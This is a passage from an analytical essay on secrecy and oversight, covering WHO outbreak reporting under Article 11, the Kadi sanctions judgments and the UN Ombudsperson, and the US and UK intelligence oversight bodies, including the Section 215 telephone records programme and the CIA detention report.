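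The WHO was still more open than in 2009, because it published the participants' names on the first day and a report of their reasoning afterwards. But it reported only a consensus, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had serious doubts. The American board did better by publishing its vote and the minority's reasons without revealing how to make the virus. This shows that a body can describe a disagreement about dangerous research while protecting the research. Even so, one board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers of the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. Nobody outside the closed session could easily check his claim.

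Withholding a method makes sense only if the method would stay secret and the secrecy would prevent more harm than it caused. Participants at the WHO meeting had good reasons to doubt that the methods in the ferret papers would stay secret. They and the American board accepted that future research might need restricted access, and the board urged the US government to prepare a secure system for it.

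### Article 11 and reports from governments

The government of the country where an outbreak starts usually has the most important information about it. The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. Article 11 limits what the WHO may do with that notification.

The WHO can use the notification to check the facts, assess the danger and offer help. Unless the country agrees, it cannot generally share the information with other governments until one of four conditions holds:

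- The Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- The WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the country cannot carry them out.
- The scale of travel or trade involved requires immediate international controls.

Even then, the WHO must consult the country first, and it sends the information to other governments in confidence, normally through a secure website. It may also tell the public if other information about the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative account. The WHO is therefore unlikely to be the first to warn the public about an outbreak that a government has reported to it in confidence. Article 11 restricts the WHO less when it learns of an outbreak from the press or other unofficial sources, although it must normally ask the government to verify such reports.

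This secrecy is supposed to encourage governments to report early. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days, an example of the adaptation cost that Carnegie and Carson describe. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and dozens of countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. The South African government complained that it was being punished for good science.

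The Fineberg review had found a similar problem in 2009. Some countries restricted travel or trade more than the WHO advised. The regulations required those whose measures significantly disrupted travel or trade to tell the WHO without being asked, but apparently none did. The regulations contain no penalty for failing to report. The review suggested naming these countries on the WHO's secure website and posting their reasons, or noting that they had given none. This would put some pressure on the governments whose reactions make early reporting costly.

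### The proposal to publish without consent

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response to Covid-19. In May 2021 the panel recommended letting the WHO publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without a government's prior approval. It also wanted WHO investigators to be able to reach outbreak sites at short notice.

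The panel's case is strong when a few days' delay could let a disease spread around the world. Other governments can check travellers and prepare hospitals only if they know what to look for, and doctors who never see the WHO's secure website need the warning too. The usual reasons for secrecy are also weak for basic facts about an outbreak. The WHO can publish the number of people with an unexplained pneumonia without revealing a trade secret or identifying a patient.

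But the early days of Covid-19 suggest that a right to publish would have solved only part of the problem. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and published its first report on the outbreak on 5 January. In recordings the Associated Press later obtained, WHO officials complained in private that China was giving them too little information, while the organisation praised China in public. A right to publish does not help much when a government has not shared the important facts, and it could even make things worse if officials respond by reporting later.

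Governments submitted more than 300 proposed changes to the regulations and agreed on a much smaller set in June 2024. These amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, as WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) announced. They created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and required countries to set up a national authority to carry out the regulations. But governments did not adopt the panel's main proposal on publication. Article 11 still sets conditions on sharing a government's report, and the WHO must still consult the country first. The United States rejected all the amendments, so they do not bind it.

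A narrower change might have a better chance of acceptance. The WHO could be allowed to publish the location, number of cases and suspected cause after a short deadline, unless the government identified a specific harm. Patient records would remain confidential. This could still discourage reports, so governments would also need to limit unjustified travel bans or compensate for them. They can consider Article 11 again in 2027, when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, is due to review how the amended regulations are working.

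## The Security Council's sanctions lists: secret evidence and the Kadi cases

Most international oversight bodies deal with governments, but a committee of the UN Security Council can impose sanctions on individuals. On 17 October 2001 it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaeda. Every UN member then had to freeze his money and property, and the European Union did so two days later. No court had convicted Kadi of anything, and the committee gave him neither reasons nor evidence.

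The Security Council set up the committee in October 1999 to enforce sanctions on the Taliban, and all fifteen Council members sit on it. In December 2000 the Council extended the sanctions to bin Laden's associates and told the committee to keep a list of names, based on information from governments. At the time, a name went on the list unless a member objected within 48 hours. The government proposing a name did not have to show the others its intelligence, and few members wanted to object in the weeks after the 11 September attacks.

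The United States supplied Kadi's name, five days after its Treasury had put him on its own terrorism list. A government that wanted to tell him why he was listed might have been unable to, because the third-party rule bars an intelligence service from passing on intelligence without the consent of whoever supplied it.

Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. In November 2001 the committee listed Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation connected to a Somali money-transfer network. Staff of the US 9/11 Commission later reported that investigators could not substantiate the claim that the network financed Al-Qaeda.

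### Why a European court reviewed a UN decision

Kadi sued the EU in December 2001. In 2005 its lower court, now called the General Court, ruled against him. It held that when a measure carried out a Security Council decision, it could check the measure only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned this ruling on 3 September 2008. NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reproduces the judgment.

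The court based its reasoning on the EU's own treaties. Every EU law must respect fundamental rights, and judges must be able to check that it does. No international agreement, not even the UN Charter, can remove this protection.

The judges then distinguished the EU regulation that froze Kadi's assets from the UN resolution behind it. They accepted that they could not review the resolution. But the UN Charter lets each country choose how to carry out the Council's decisions, and the EU had chosen to do so through its own law. Annulling that law would not affect the resolution's authority in international law.

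This distinction works better in legal theory than in practice. The resolution gave the EU no choice about whose assets to freeze, so striking down the regulation could leave its member states in breach of their UN obligations.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the court should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable hearing. Since 2007, listed people had been able to ask a UN office called the focal point to remove them from the list. The court found this inadequate. Only the government of the applicant's country of citizenship or residence could comment on the request, and any member of the committee could block the removal. The committee did not have to show the applicant any evidence or explain a refusal.

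### The duty to give reasons

The court held that the EU must tell a listed person the grounds for the decision when it freezes the assets or as soon as possible afterwards. The EU does not have to warn the person before the freeze, because he could then move his money. Security might also justify withholding some evidence, but it could not exempt the whole decision from review.

The EU had given Kadi no evidence in nearly seven years, and it gave the judges none either. The judges found that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him and Al Barakaat, but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. They added that the freeze might still prove justified.

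On 21 October 2008 the committee's chairman released a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi. The Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to respond. Kadi sent documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped criminal inquiries into him, and asked to see the evidence. On 28 November the Commission decided to keep him on the list. It had seen only the summary, so it had little basis for rejecting his answers. In 2010 the General Court annulled this decision too, finding that the Commission had respected his rights only in a "purely formal and superficial sense".

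### How a court should treat evidence it cannot see

The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain appealed, with the support of thirteen other governments. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) rejected their appeals and set out how judges should handle such a case:

1. The EU authority must give the listed person at least the UN's summary of reasons, and examine his reply carefully and impartially. If it needs more evidence, it can ask the committee and, through it, the government that proposed the name.
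2. If he sues, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded. He does not have to prove his innocence. One specific and substantiated reason can be enough to keep him on the list.
3. Judges can ask the authority for any relevant evidence, and secrecy is no excuse for keeping it from them.
4. If the authority cannot produce the evidence, the judges decide on the material they have. They disregard any reason that this material does not support.
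5. If the authority produces evidence but wants to hide it from the listed person, the judges check whether security really requires this. If it does not and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they ignore that evidence.
6. If the secrecy is justified, the judges can consider giving him a summary. They must also decide whether the evidence is less convincing because he could not answer it.

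The court then applied this test to each allegation in the committee's summary.

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| He ran the Muwafaq Foundation, which joined Al-Qaeda in 2001 | It was a charity and had closed by 1998 | Specific, but nobody produced evidence of the link |
| In 1992 he hired a man who had agreements with bin Laden | He hired him to help refugees and had no reason to suspect him | Perhaps enough for a listing in 2002, but too old to justify one in 2008 |
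| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man, and knew of no such support | Specific, but the court could not check the statement |
| Planning for an attack "may have taken place" at a bank he partly owned | He had invested for commercial reasons, and audits found no link to terrorism | Specific, but nobody produced evidence of the planning |
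| His Albanian firms passed money to extremists | He called the allegations too vague to rebut | Too vague, with no firms, dates or recipients named |

The Court of Justice was less strict than the General Court in one way, because it did not blame the Commission for failing to disclose evidence it had never received. But it examined the facts more closely. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) suggests that the court may therefore have come closer than the General Court to judging the UN's own grounds for the listing.

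The European judges decided that when evidence is withheld, the disadvantage should fall on the authorities relying on it. This seems right, since a listed person cannot disprove documents he has never seen. The rule also gives a government a reason to release whatever it safely can. The judgment does not show that Kadi was innocent. A federal court in Washington had upheld his American listing in March 2012, although American judges defer heavily to officials in such cases.

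### The gist and the special advocate

The 2013 judgment left open how a person can answer evidence that has to stay secret. Britain had already tried special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent the affected person's interests in closed hearings. They can read the secret material, argue that the government should disclose more of it, and challenge the rest.

The main weakness of this system is that the advocate may not freely discuss the evidence with the person it concerns. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (vLex) describes British rules under which the two need permission to communicate once the advocate has received the secret material. If a secret report places the person at a meeting in Paris, the advocate cannot ask him where he was that day without permission.

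A gist is a summary of secret evidence that is detailed enough for the affected person to answer that evidence. In February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* when a person must receive one. The court, which is separate from the EU, heard a complaint from eleven foreigners whom Britain had detained without charge after the September 11 attacks. The government suspected them of terrorism but could not deport most of them because they might face torture.

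The judges accepted that the government could keep some evidence from the detainees, but each detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. Some had received details such as the dates and places of meetings with named suspects, and the court thought they could answer these without seeing the underlying evidence. Others had received little more than a general claim that they belonged to an extremist group. In two other cases, the government disclosed evidence that large sums had moved through one man's bank account and that another had helped raise money through fraud, but it withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The court found the procedure unfair to four of the eleven.

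In June 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. It held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), as reported in The Times, that suspects had to receive enough information to give their special advocates "effective instructions". Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, agreed only because he felt bound by the European ruling, which he thought was wrong and feared would make control orders unworkable.

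His concern was reasonable, because even a short gist would sometimes expose an informant. The government must then choose between protecting the informant and keeping the order in force. But a special advocate is of limited use without a gist. If Kadi had had one, he could have told the advocate little about unnamed Albanian firms and unnamed extremists.

### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to the criticism in stages. In June 2008, shortly before the first Kadi judgment, it told the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for listing each name. In December 2009 it created the Office of the Ombudsperson to independently review requests for removal. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became Ombudsperson in 2010.

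The Ombudsperson first spends about four months collecting information from governments, including the one that proposed the name. The Ombudsperson spends the next two months in dialogue with the petitioner, putting the allegations to him and hearing his answers. Both periods can run longer. The Ombudsperson also does independent research and interviews experts, according to United Nations (2024). The committee then receives a full report assessing whether there is currently a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the name on the list.

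At first the Ombudsperson's report had little force, because removal still required every committee member to agree. In June 2011 the Council reversed this rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. Any member can instead refer the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In the office's first decade, the committee did not overturn any recommendation to remove a name.

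Kadi used this procedure, and the committee removed him on 5 October 2012, nine months before he won his last case in Europe.

The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to share intelligence. Some governments have signed arrangements to show the office classified material, and others decide case by case. If a government refuses, the Ombudsperson must reach a conclusion from the remaining information, so a listing that depends on the withheld intelligence may fail. The European court takes a similar approach, but a petitioner to the Ombudsperson has weaker rights than he would in court. He cannot see the secret evidence and may never learn which government accused him. The European court accordingly held in 2013 that the UN procedure, even with its improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The office is also fragile, and the post was vacant for almost a year from August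 2017.

By the second half of 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through this process (United Nations, 2024). It granted 71 requests and refused 31, which took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. By February 2018, it had granted 57 requests and refused 17 (United Nations, 2018). It granted only half of the 28 requests it decided after that, compared with about three-quarters before. One likely explanation is that people against whom the case was weak applied first, but the totals alone cannot confirm this.

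Only people and organisations on the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda list can go to the Ombudsperson. On the same day in 2011 that the Council strengthened the office, it moved the Taliban to a separate list that the office does not cover. People on this and other lists, including those for North Korea, Libya, Yemen, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have to use the focal point instead. In July 2024 the Council gave the focal point more power to gather information and speak with petitioners, but it is still much weaker than the Ombudsperson. The difference is hard to justify, because an asset freeze does the same damage whichever list a person is on.

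### Did the courts endanger collective action?

The governments that appealed in 2010 argued that sanctions work only if every country applies them at once and without exceptions. They said that if European judges could release one person's money, he could move it through Europe, and courts elsewhere might start rejecting names too. They also warned that the intelligence behind a listing usually reached the committee in confidence, so the EU might have no way to obtain it. Emanuele Ottolenghi of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, was blunter: "The courts are making policy and they have overstepped their boundaries" (FDD, 2013).

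Despite the judgments, Kadi's assets in the EU stayed frozen until the UN itself removed him from its list. The court delayed the effect of its 2008 ruling, and the Commission relisted him before the delay ended. The 2010 annulment could not take effect while the appeals were pending. The judges also let governments withhold evidence from a listed person for good security reasons, as long as the court could examine it.

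Review probably helped keep the system lawful in Europe. National judges were also increasingly unwilling to accept it, and in January 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down the order that enforced the UN list there. Parliament had to pass emergency legislation to keep other terrorism-related freezes in force. The Ombudsperson gave governments a stronger defence against such challenges. The timing suggests that the first Kadi judgment hastened the reform, though several governments had been asking for fairer procedures for years. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of review has made governments reluctant to propose names. Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma suggests that it could, since a government may drop a listing rather than risk exposing a source.

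### What the public can learn

The Kadi judgments protect people and organisations whose assets the EU freezes. They give journalists and voters no right to the evidence. They bind EU institutions but not the UN committee, which is immune from the jurisdiction of national courts. The public has benefited indirectly, because the committee now publishes its summaries of reasons online.

The Ombudsperson's work is mostly confidential. According to United Nations (2021), a petitioner's name normally stays secret during the review, and the office never reveals it if the committee refuses the request. This protects people from further publicity about an accusation of terrorism, but prevents outsiders from comparing successful and failed requests. Even in Kadi's case, where the accusations are public, the committee announced his removal without explaining it, and the Ombudsperson's report remains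 confidential.

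## National intelligence oversight: committees and courts that work in secret

Some governments oversee their intelligence agencies in a similar way to the UN Ombudsperson, who reads secret files on behalf of people who cannot see them. A few judges, legislators or appointed experts with clearance to see secrets assess the agencies' conduct for the public and report as much as the rules allow.

In the United States this arrangement grew out of scandals in the 1970s. The CIA's founding law barred it from internal security work, but a few officials secretly decided that the law had "gray areas" and kept files on more than 10,000 Americans. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, reviewed as many as 150,000 telegrams in some months. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described both cases in a speech his office published as *In Speech,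 Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (2011). Congress responded to the scandals by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve surveillance. Britain set up its own committee in 1994.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who decides what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | Eleven federal judges | Mostly the executive, which declassifies the court's opinions |
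| Senate Intelligence Committee (US) | Senators from both parties | The president, unless the full Senate votes to publish |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Up to five presidential appointees | The board, after the agencies check for classified material |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Nine members of Parliament's two houses | The prime minister, after consulting the committee |

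### A public law with a secret meaning

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to approve the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that nearly all the country's calling records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. The court agreed and renewed its order about every 90 days.

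The telephone records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), analysts started with a number that a designated official reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. They could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach 65,640 numbers.

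Nobody could have guessed this programme from reading Section 215. The board later found four ways in which the programme did not fit the law:

- The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Calling the whole nation's records "relevant" left the word with almost no meaning.
- Telephone companies had to supply new records every day, although the law covered only records they already held.
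- The law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

An opposing lawyer would probably have raised these points in 2006, but the court heard only from the government. Its judges wrote detailed rules for handling the records but no opinion explaining why the law allowed the government to collect them. The court issued its first such opinion in August 2013, after the programme had leaked. Former judges told the board that they were comfortable hearing one side when they considered a single wiretap, but thought opposing arguments would have greatly improved their decisions about whole new programmes.

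### What the court caught

The court enforced its rules once it learned that the NSA was breaking them. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that an NSA system was automatically comparing each day's new records with a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test the court required. The lawyers promptly told the court.

The NSA said it had thought the rules applied only to records it had already archived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. For the next six months, Walton made the agency get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search.

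This was a serious penalty, and the board later saw no sign that officials had misused the records in bad faith. But the violations had happened daily for more than two years before the court heard of them. Walton acknowledged that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme. He let the collection continue, largely because officials kept telling him it was vital to national security. The public did not learn of any of this until 2013.

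### Senators who knew but could not say

Wyden and his colleague Mark Udall of Colorado knew how the government was interpreting Section 215 because they sat on the intelligence committee. Most members of Congress knew much less. Before voting to extend the law in 2010, they could read a five-page briefing paper in a secure room, but could not copy it or take their notes away. The paper contained no legal analysis, and members' personal staff could not get the clearance to help them with it. Before the next extension, in 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not offer the updated paper to the rest of the House.

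In May 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not say that he meant telephone records. He accepted that intelligence agencies must protect the people and techniques they use to collect intelligence, but argued that "the law itself should never be secret". He and Udall proposed requiring the attorney general to publish the government's legal interpretation without describing any programme. They withdrew the proposal in return for a committee hearing.

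That September, the two senators wrote to the attorney general that the public would "eventually and inevitably" discover the gap between the law's text and its official meaning, according to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011). In another letter, reported by Common Dreams (2012), they disputed the government's claims about how much the secret operation mattered to national security.

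At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but could not correct it in public. The Intercept (2026) describes the question as an attempt to make Clapper acknowledge the collection months before it leaked.

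Wyden did have a legal way to speak. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. But the Senate can punish or expel a member who reveals secrets. Its rules also let the intelligence committee vote to publish classified information, with the full Senate deciding if the president objects. Two dissenters could not win that vote while the committee's leaders supported the programme. They could only give hints, which had to be so vague that they were easy to ignore, and listeners could not tell whether Wyden was right.

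### The board's verdict and the reforms of 2015

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian reported the bulk collection, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate. Congress had made the board an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before the Guardian's story.

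The board read classified court opinions, received secret briefings and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. In January 2014 it reported that it could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise the records mostly duplicated what the FBI could collect itself, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

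This is strong evidence, because the board had access to the secret record and let the agencies check its draft for factual errors. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme was illegal, while Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed. Brand thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, since the records might be useful in a future emergency. That is a fair argument for keeping such a tool available, but it does not explain why the court and the committees heard for seven years that the programme was vital.

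In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection programme. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the programme and changed how the surveillance court works. The court must now appoint an outside expert when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it explains why that would be inappropriate. These experts advise the judges, whereas Britain's special advocates represent a particular person. The executive must also publish the court's significant opinions as fully as it can, or at least summarise them.

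### The ruling that missed its deadline

A 2026 dispute showed how much the duty to publish depends on the government's willingness to obey it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This includes their messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search. On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed an opinion that criticised some of these searches but authorised another year of collection.

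*Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (IBTimes UK) cites press reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without legally required approvals and records. The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the opinion or summarise its legal conclusions. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in July that he expected to meet this deadline, but *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in late September that he had not. A month later, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and the names of the officials responsible for the delay.

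The Justice Department was reportedly appealing against the ruling, which might explain some caution, but a summary of the legal conclusions would not have prejudiced the appeal. The request for publication by 15 May was bipartisan, made by the Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its Democratic vice-chairman.

Meanwhile, the government was citing its record to persuade Congress to renew Section 702. In a fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling, it said the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9 per cent of its searches for Americans' messages. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, points out that agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not review them. He is a critic of the programme, and the opinion might show that the problem was smaller than he thinks. If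 he is right, the official figure leaves out the searches that worried the court.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the March ruling allows collection to continue until March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Congress was still arguing at the time over whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill.

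Wyden is again warning about classified matters, as he did in 2011. Before a Senate vote in June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read in a secure office. He has also warned of a separate secret interpretation of Section 702. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a speech in which he said that he had asked several administrations to declassify it and all had refused. His record is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but voters still cannot tell what the interpretation is.

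### An oversight board without a quorum

In January 2025 the White House dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the board that had judged the telephone programme, without giving a reason. The chair, another Democrat, was also leaving. That left one Republican and no quorum, the minimum number of members the board needs to act. The Record reported that staff could continue work the board had already approved but that the board could not open or close projects.

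LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton, who had disciplined the NSA in 2009, ruled in their favour, this time sitting as a district judge. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling on 1 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court thought the government would probably win because the president can remove such officials at will unless a law clearly says otherwise, and the board's law does not. LeBlanc and Felten argued that their removal would stop the board from doing its job. The D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still let the removals stand for the time being.

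In December 2025 the same appeals court upheld the president's dismissal of officials at two other agencies, even though the law expressly protected them (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*, 2025). LeBlanc and Felten have no such protection, so their chances look poor. Under this approach, a president can stop the board from opening new inquiries by dismissing members and not replacing them.

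### The Senate's report on CIA detention

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and tortured some of them. Until September 2006, it told only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its interrogation methods. The committee's other members learned of the methods on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to open a full inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation program, with evidence that the CIA had misled it and destroyed videotapes of interrogations. More than five years later, the committee published a 499-page summary of its *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages, so the public received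 about 7 per cent of it.

The summary covered 119 detainees. It concluded that the CIA's harsh methods were not an effective way to get accurate information and that the agency had repeatedly misinformed the White House and Congress. The CIA admitted making serious mistakes but maintained that detainees had provided useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee objected that its staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The staff had instead worked from millions of pages of the CIA's own records, which made it hard to dismiss the findings as hearsay.

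In April 2014 the committee voted to send the summary to President Barack Obama for declassification. The White House was formally in charge of the redactions, but The Intercept (2014) pointed out that the CIA, the agency under investigation, made them in practice. The first version came back in August with almost 15 per cent of the text blacked out.

The hardest argument was about the pseudonyms the committee had given CIA officers so that readers could follow one person through the story. The CIA wanted many of these removed too. Its concern was reasonable, because a pseudonym links an officer's postings, dates and tasks, which might let a foreign intelligence service identify the officer. But without pseudonyms, readers could not tell whether the same officer was involved in several failures. The committee gave up most of the pseudonyms and published the summary on 9 December 2014.

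The dispute also showed how far an agency might go to resist its overseers. The CIA's director apologised after the agency's inspector general confirmed that staff had searched computers the committee's investigators were using. The full study remains secret. VICE News reported that the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, decided not to seek its release at the time. In 2016 an appeals court held that the public could not request it under the Freedom of Information Act because it belonged to Congress.

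### Britain's committee and the prime minister

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees seven organisations, including MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, which spies abroad. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Members routinely see highly classified material and are bound by the Official Secrets Act (Civil Service World, *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*). The committee can generally examine an operation only after it has ended, unless the prime minister or the agencies agree to an earlier review. Ministers may also withhold information from the committee.

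The Intelligence and Security Committee sends every report to the prime minister before publication. The agencies may then request cuts on the prime minister's behalf to protect information such as their targets, methods and sources, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023). The committee negotiates over these requests, but the prime minister makes the final decision. Asterisks mark each cut so that readers know something is missing.

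This system missed much of the mistreatment of detainees after 2001. In 2005 the committee reported that British intelligence staff had noted actual or possible abuse of detainees on fewer than 15 occasions. After a much longer inquiry, it reported in 2018 that staff had apparently continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services in 232 cases where they knew of or should have suspected mistreatment. The two figures count different things, but the 2005 report gave Parliament far too reassuring a picture. Even during the longer inquiry, the government refused to let the committee question most of the officers involved, and the committee ended the inquiry early.

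The prime minister also controls the timing of publication. The committee finished a report on the threat from Russia in March 2019 and, after the agencies had reviewed it, sent it to Boris Johnson on 17 October. Dominic Grieve, the chairman, expected an answer within about ten days. Johnson's office said it needed more time, and Parliament dissolved for an election on 6 November with the report still unpublished. Johnson cleared it in December, the day after he won. By then the committee no longer existed, and it had no new members until July 2020. It published the report on 21 July, 16 months after finishing it.

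The report criticised the government for not trying to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When the committee asked MI5 for written evidence on this, MI5 at first sent six lines. The government replied to the report that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that a retrospective assessment was unnecessary. No one has given a convincing security reason for withholding the report until after the election. A deadline for the prime minister's decision would have prevented most of the delay without exposing any secret.

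### The committee's complaints in 2025

In May 2025 the committee's new chairman, Lord Beamish, published a statement headed "Oversight crisis". The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained of "continued interference" by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff and budget, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. Beamish also accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*.

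Quoting the Intelligence and Security Committee, opposition spokesman Richard Holden told the House of Commons in June that about £3 billion of annual spending had "no oversight capability", and in July a minister said only that the Cabinet Office was "engaging constructively" (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2025). By December the government had granted a short-term increase in staff, and recruitment had begun. The committee welcomed these "first signs of action" but called the problems long-standing (*Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice*, 2025).

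More staff will help the committee check what the agencies tell it, but a temporary increase does not settle who controls the staff. Julian Lewis, a former chairman, raised the issue in Parliament again in February 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Cabinet Office*). The committee could at least complain in public, which an overseer with a secret budget or secret terms of reference could not have done.

### Damage from disclosure, and the case for secret oversight

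Intelligence agencies say the Snowden leaks did great harm. In November 2013 the heads of Britain's three main agencies testified in public before the Intelligence and Security Committee for the first time. John Sawers of MI6 said the leaks had put operations at risk and delighted Britain's enemies. Iain Lobban, who ran the interception agency GCHQ, said his staff had seen terrorist groups discuss the revelations and how to change their communications, and he offered to give the details in private. Clapper told Congress in January 2014 that terrorists were learning from the documents.

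Outsiders cannot check these claims, because proving them would reveal which conversations the agencies had overheard. But some damage is very likely, because Snowden took far more than the documents about Americans' telephone records. Many of the files described how agencies collect intelligence on foreign targets, and publishing those carries what Carnegie and Carson call an adaptation cost.

The claims are much less persuasive for the telephone programme's legal basis. Clapper himself told an interviewer in February 2014 that the government should have been open about the programme from the start, and that the public would probably have accepted it. An official notice that the NSA was using Section 215 for bulk collection might have led some terrorists to avoid American telephone companies. But the government could have given notice without naming a target or a source, and the board's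 findings suggest the country would have lost little intelligence.

Defenders of secret oversight can point to achievements. Walton restricted the NSA's searches, and Senate staff reconstructed the CIA's conduct from files that no journalist could have obtained. The board also needed access to secrets to judge the telephone programme, because leaked documents alone could not have shown how little the programme contributed to investigations.

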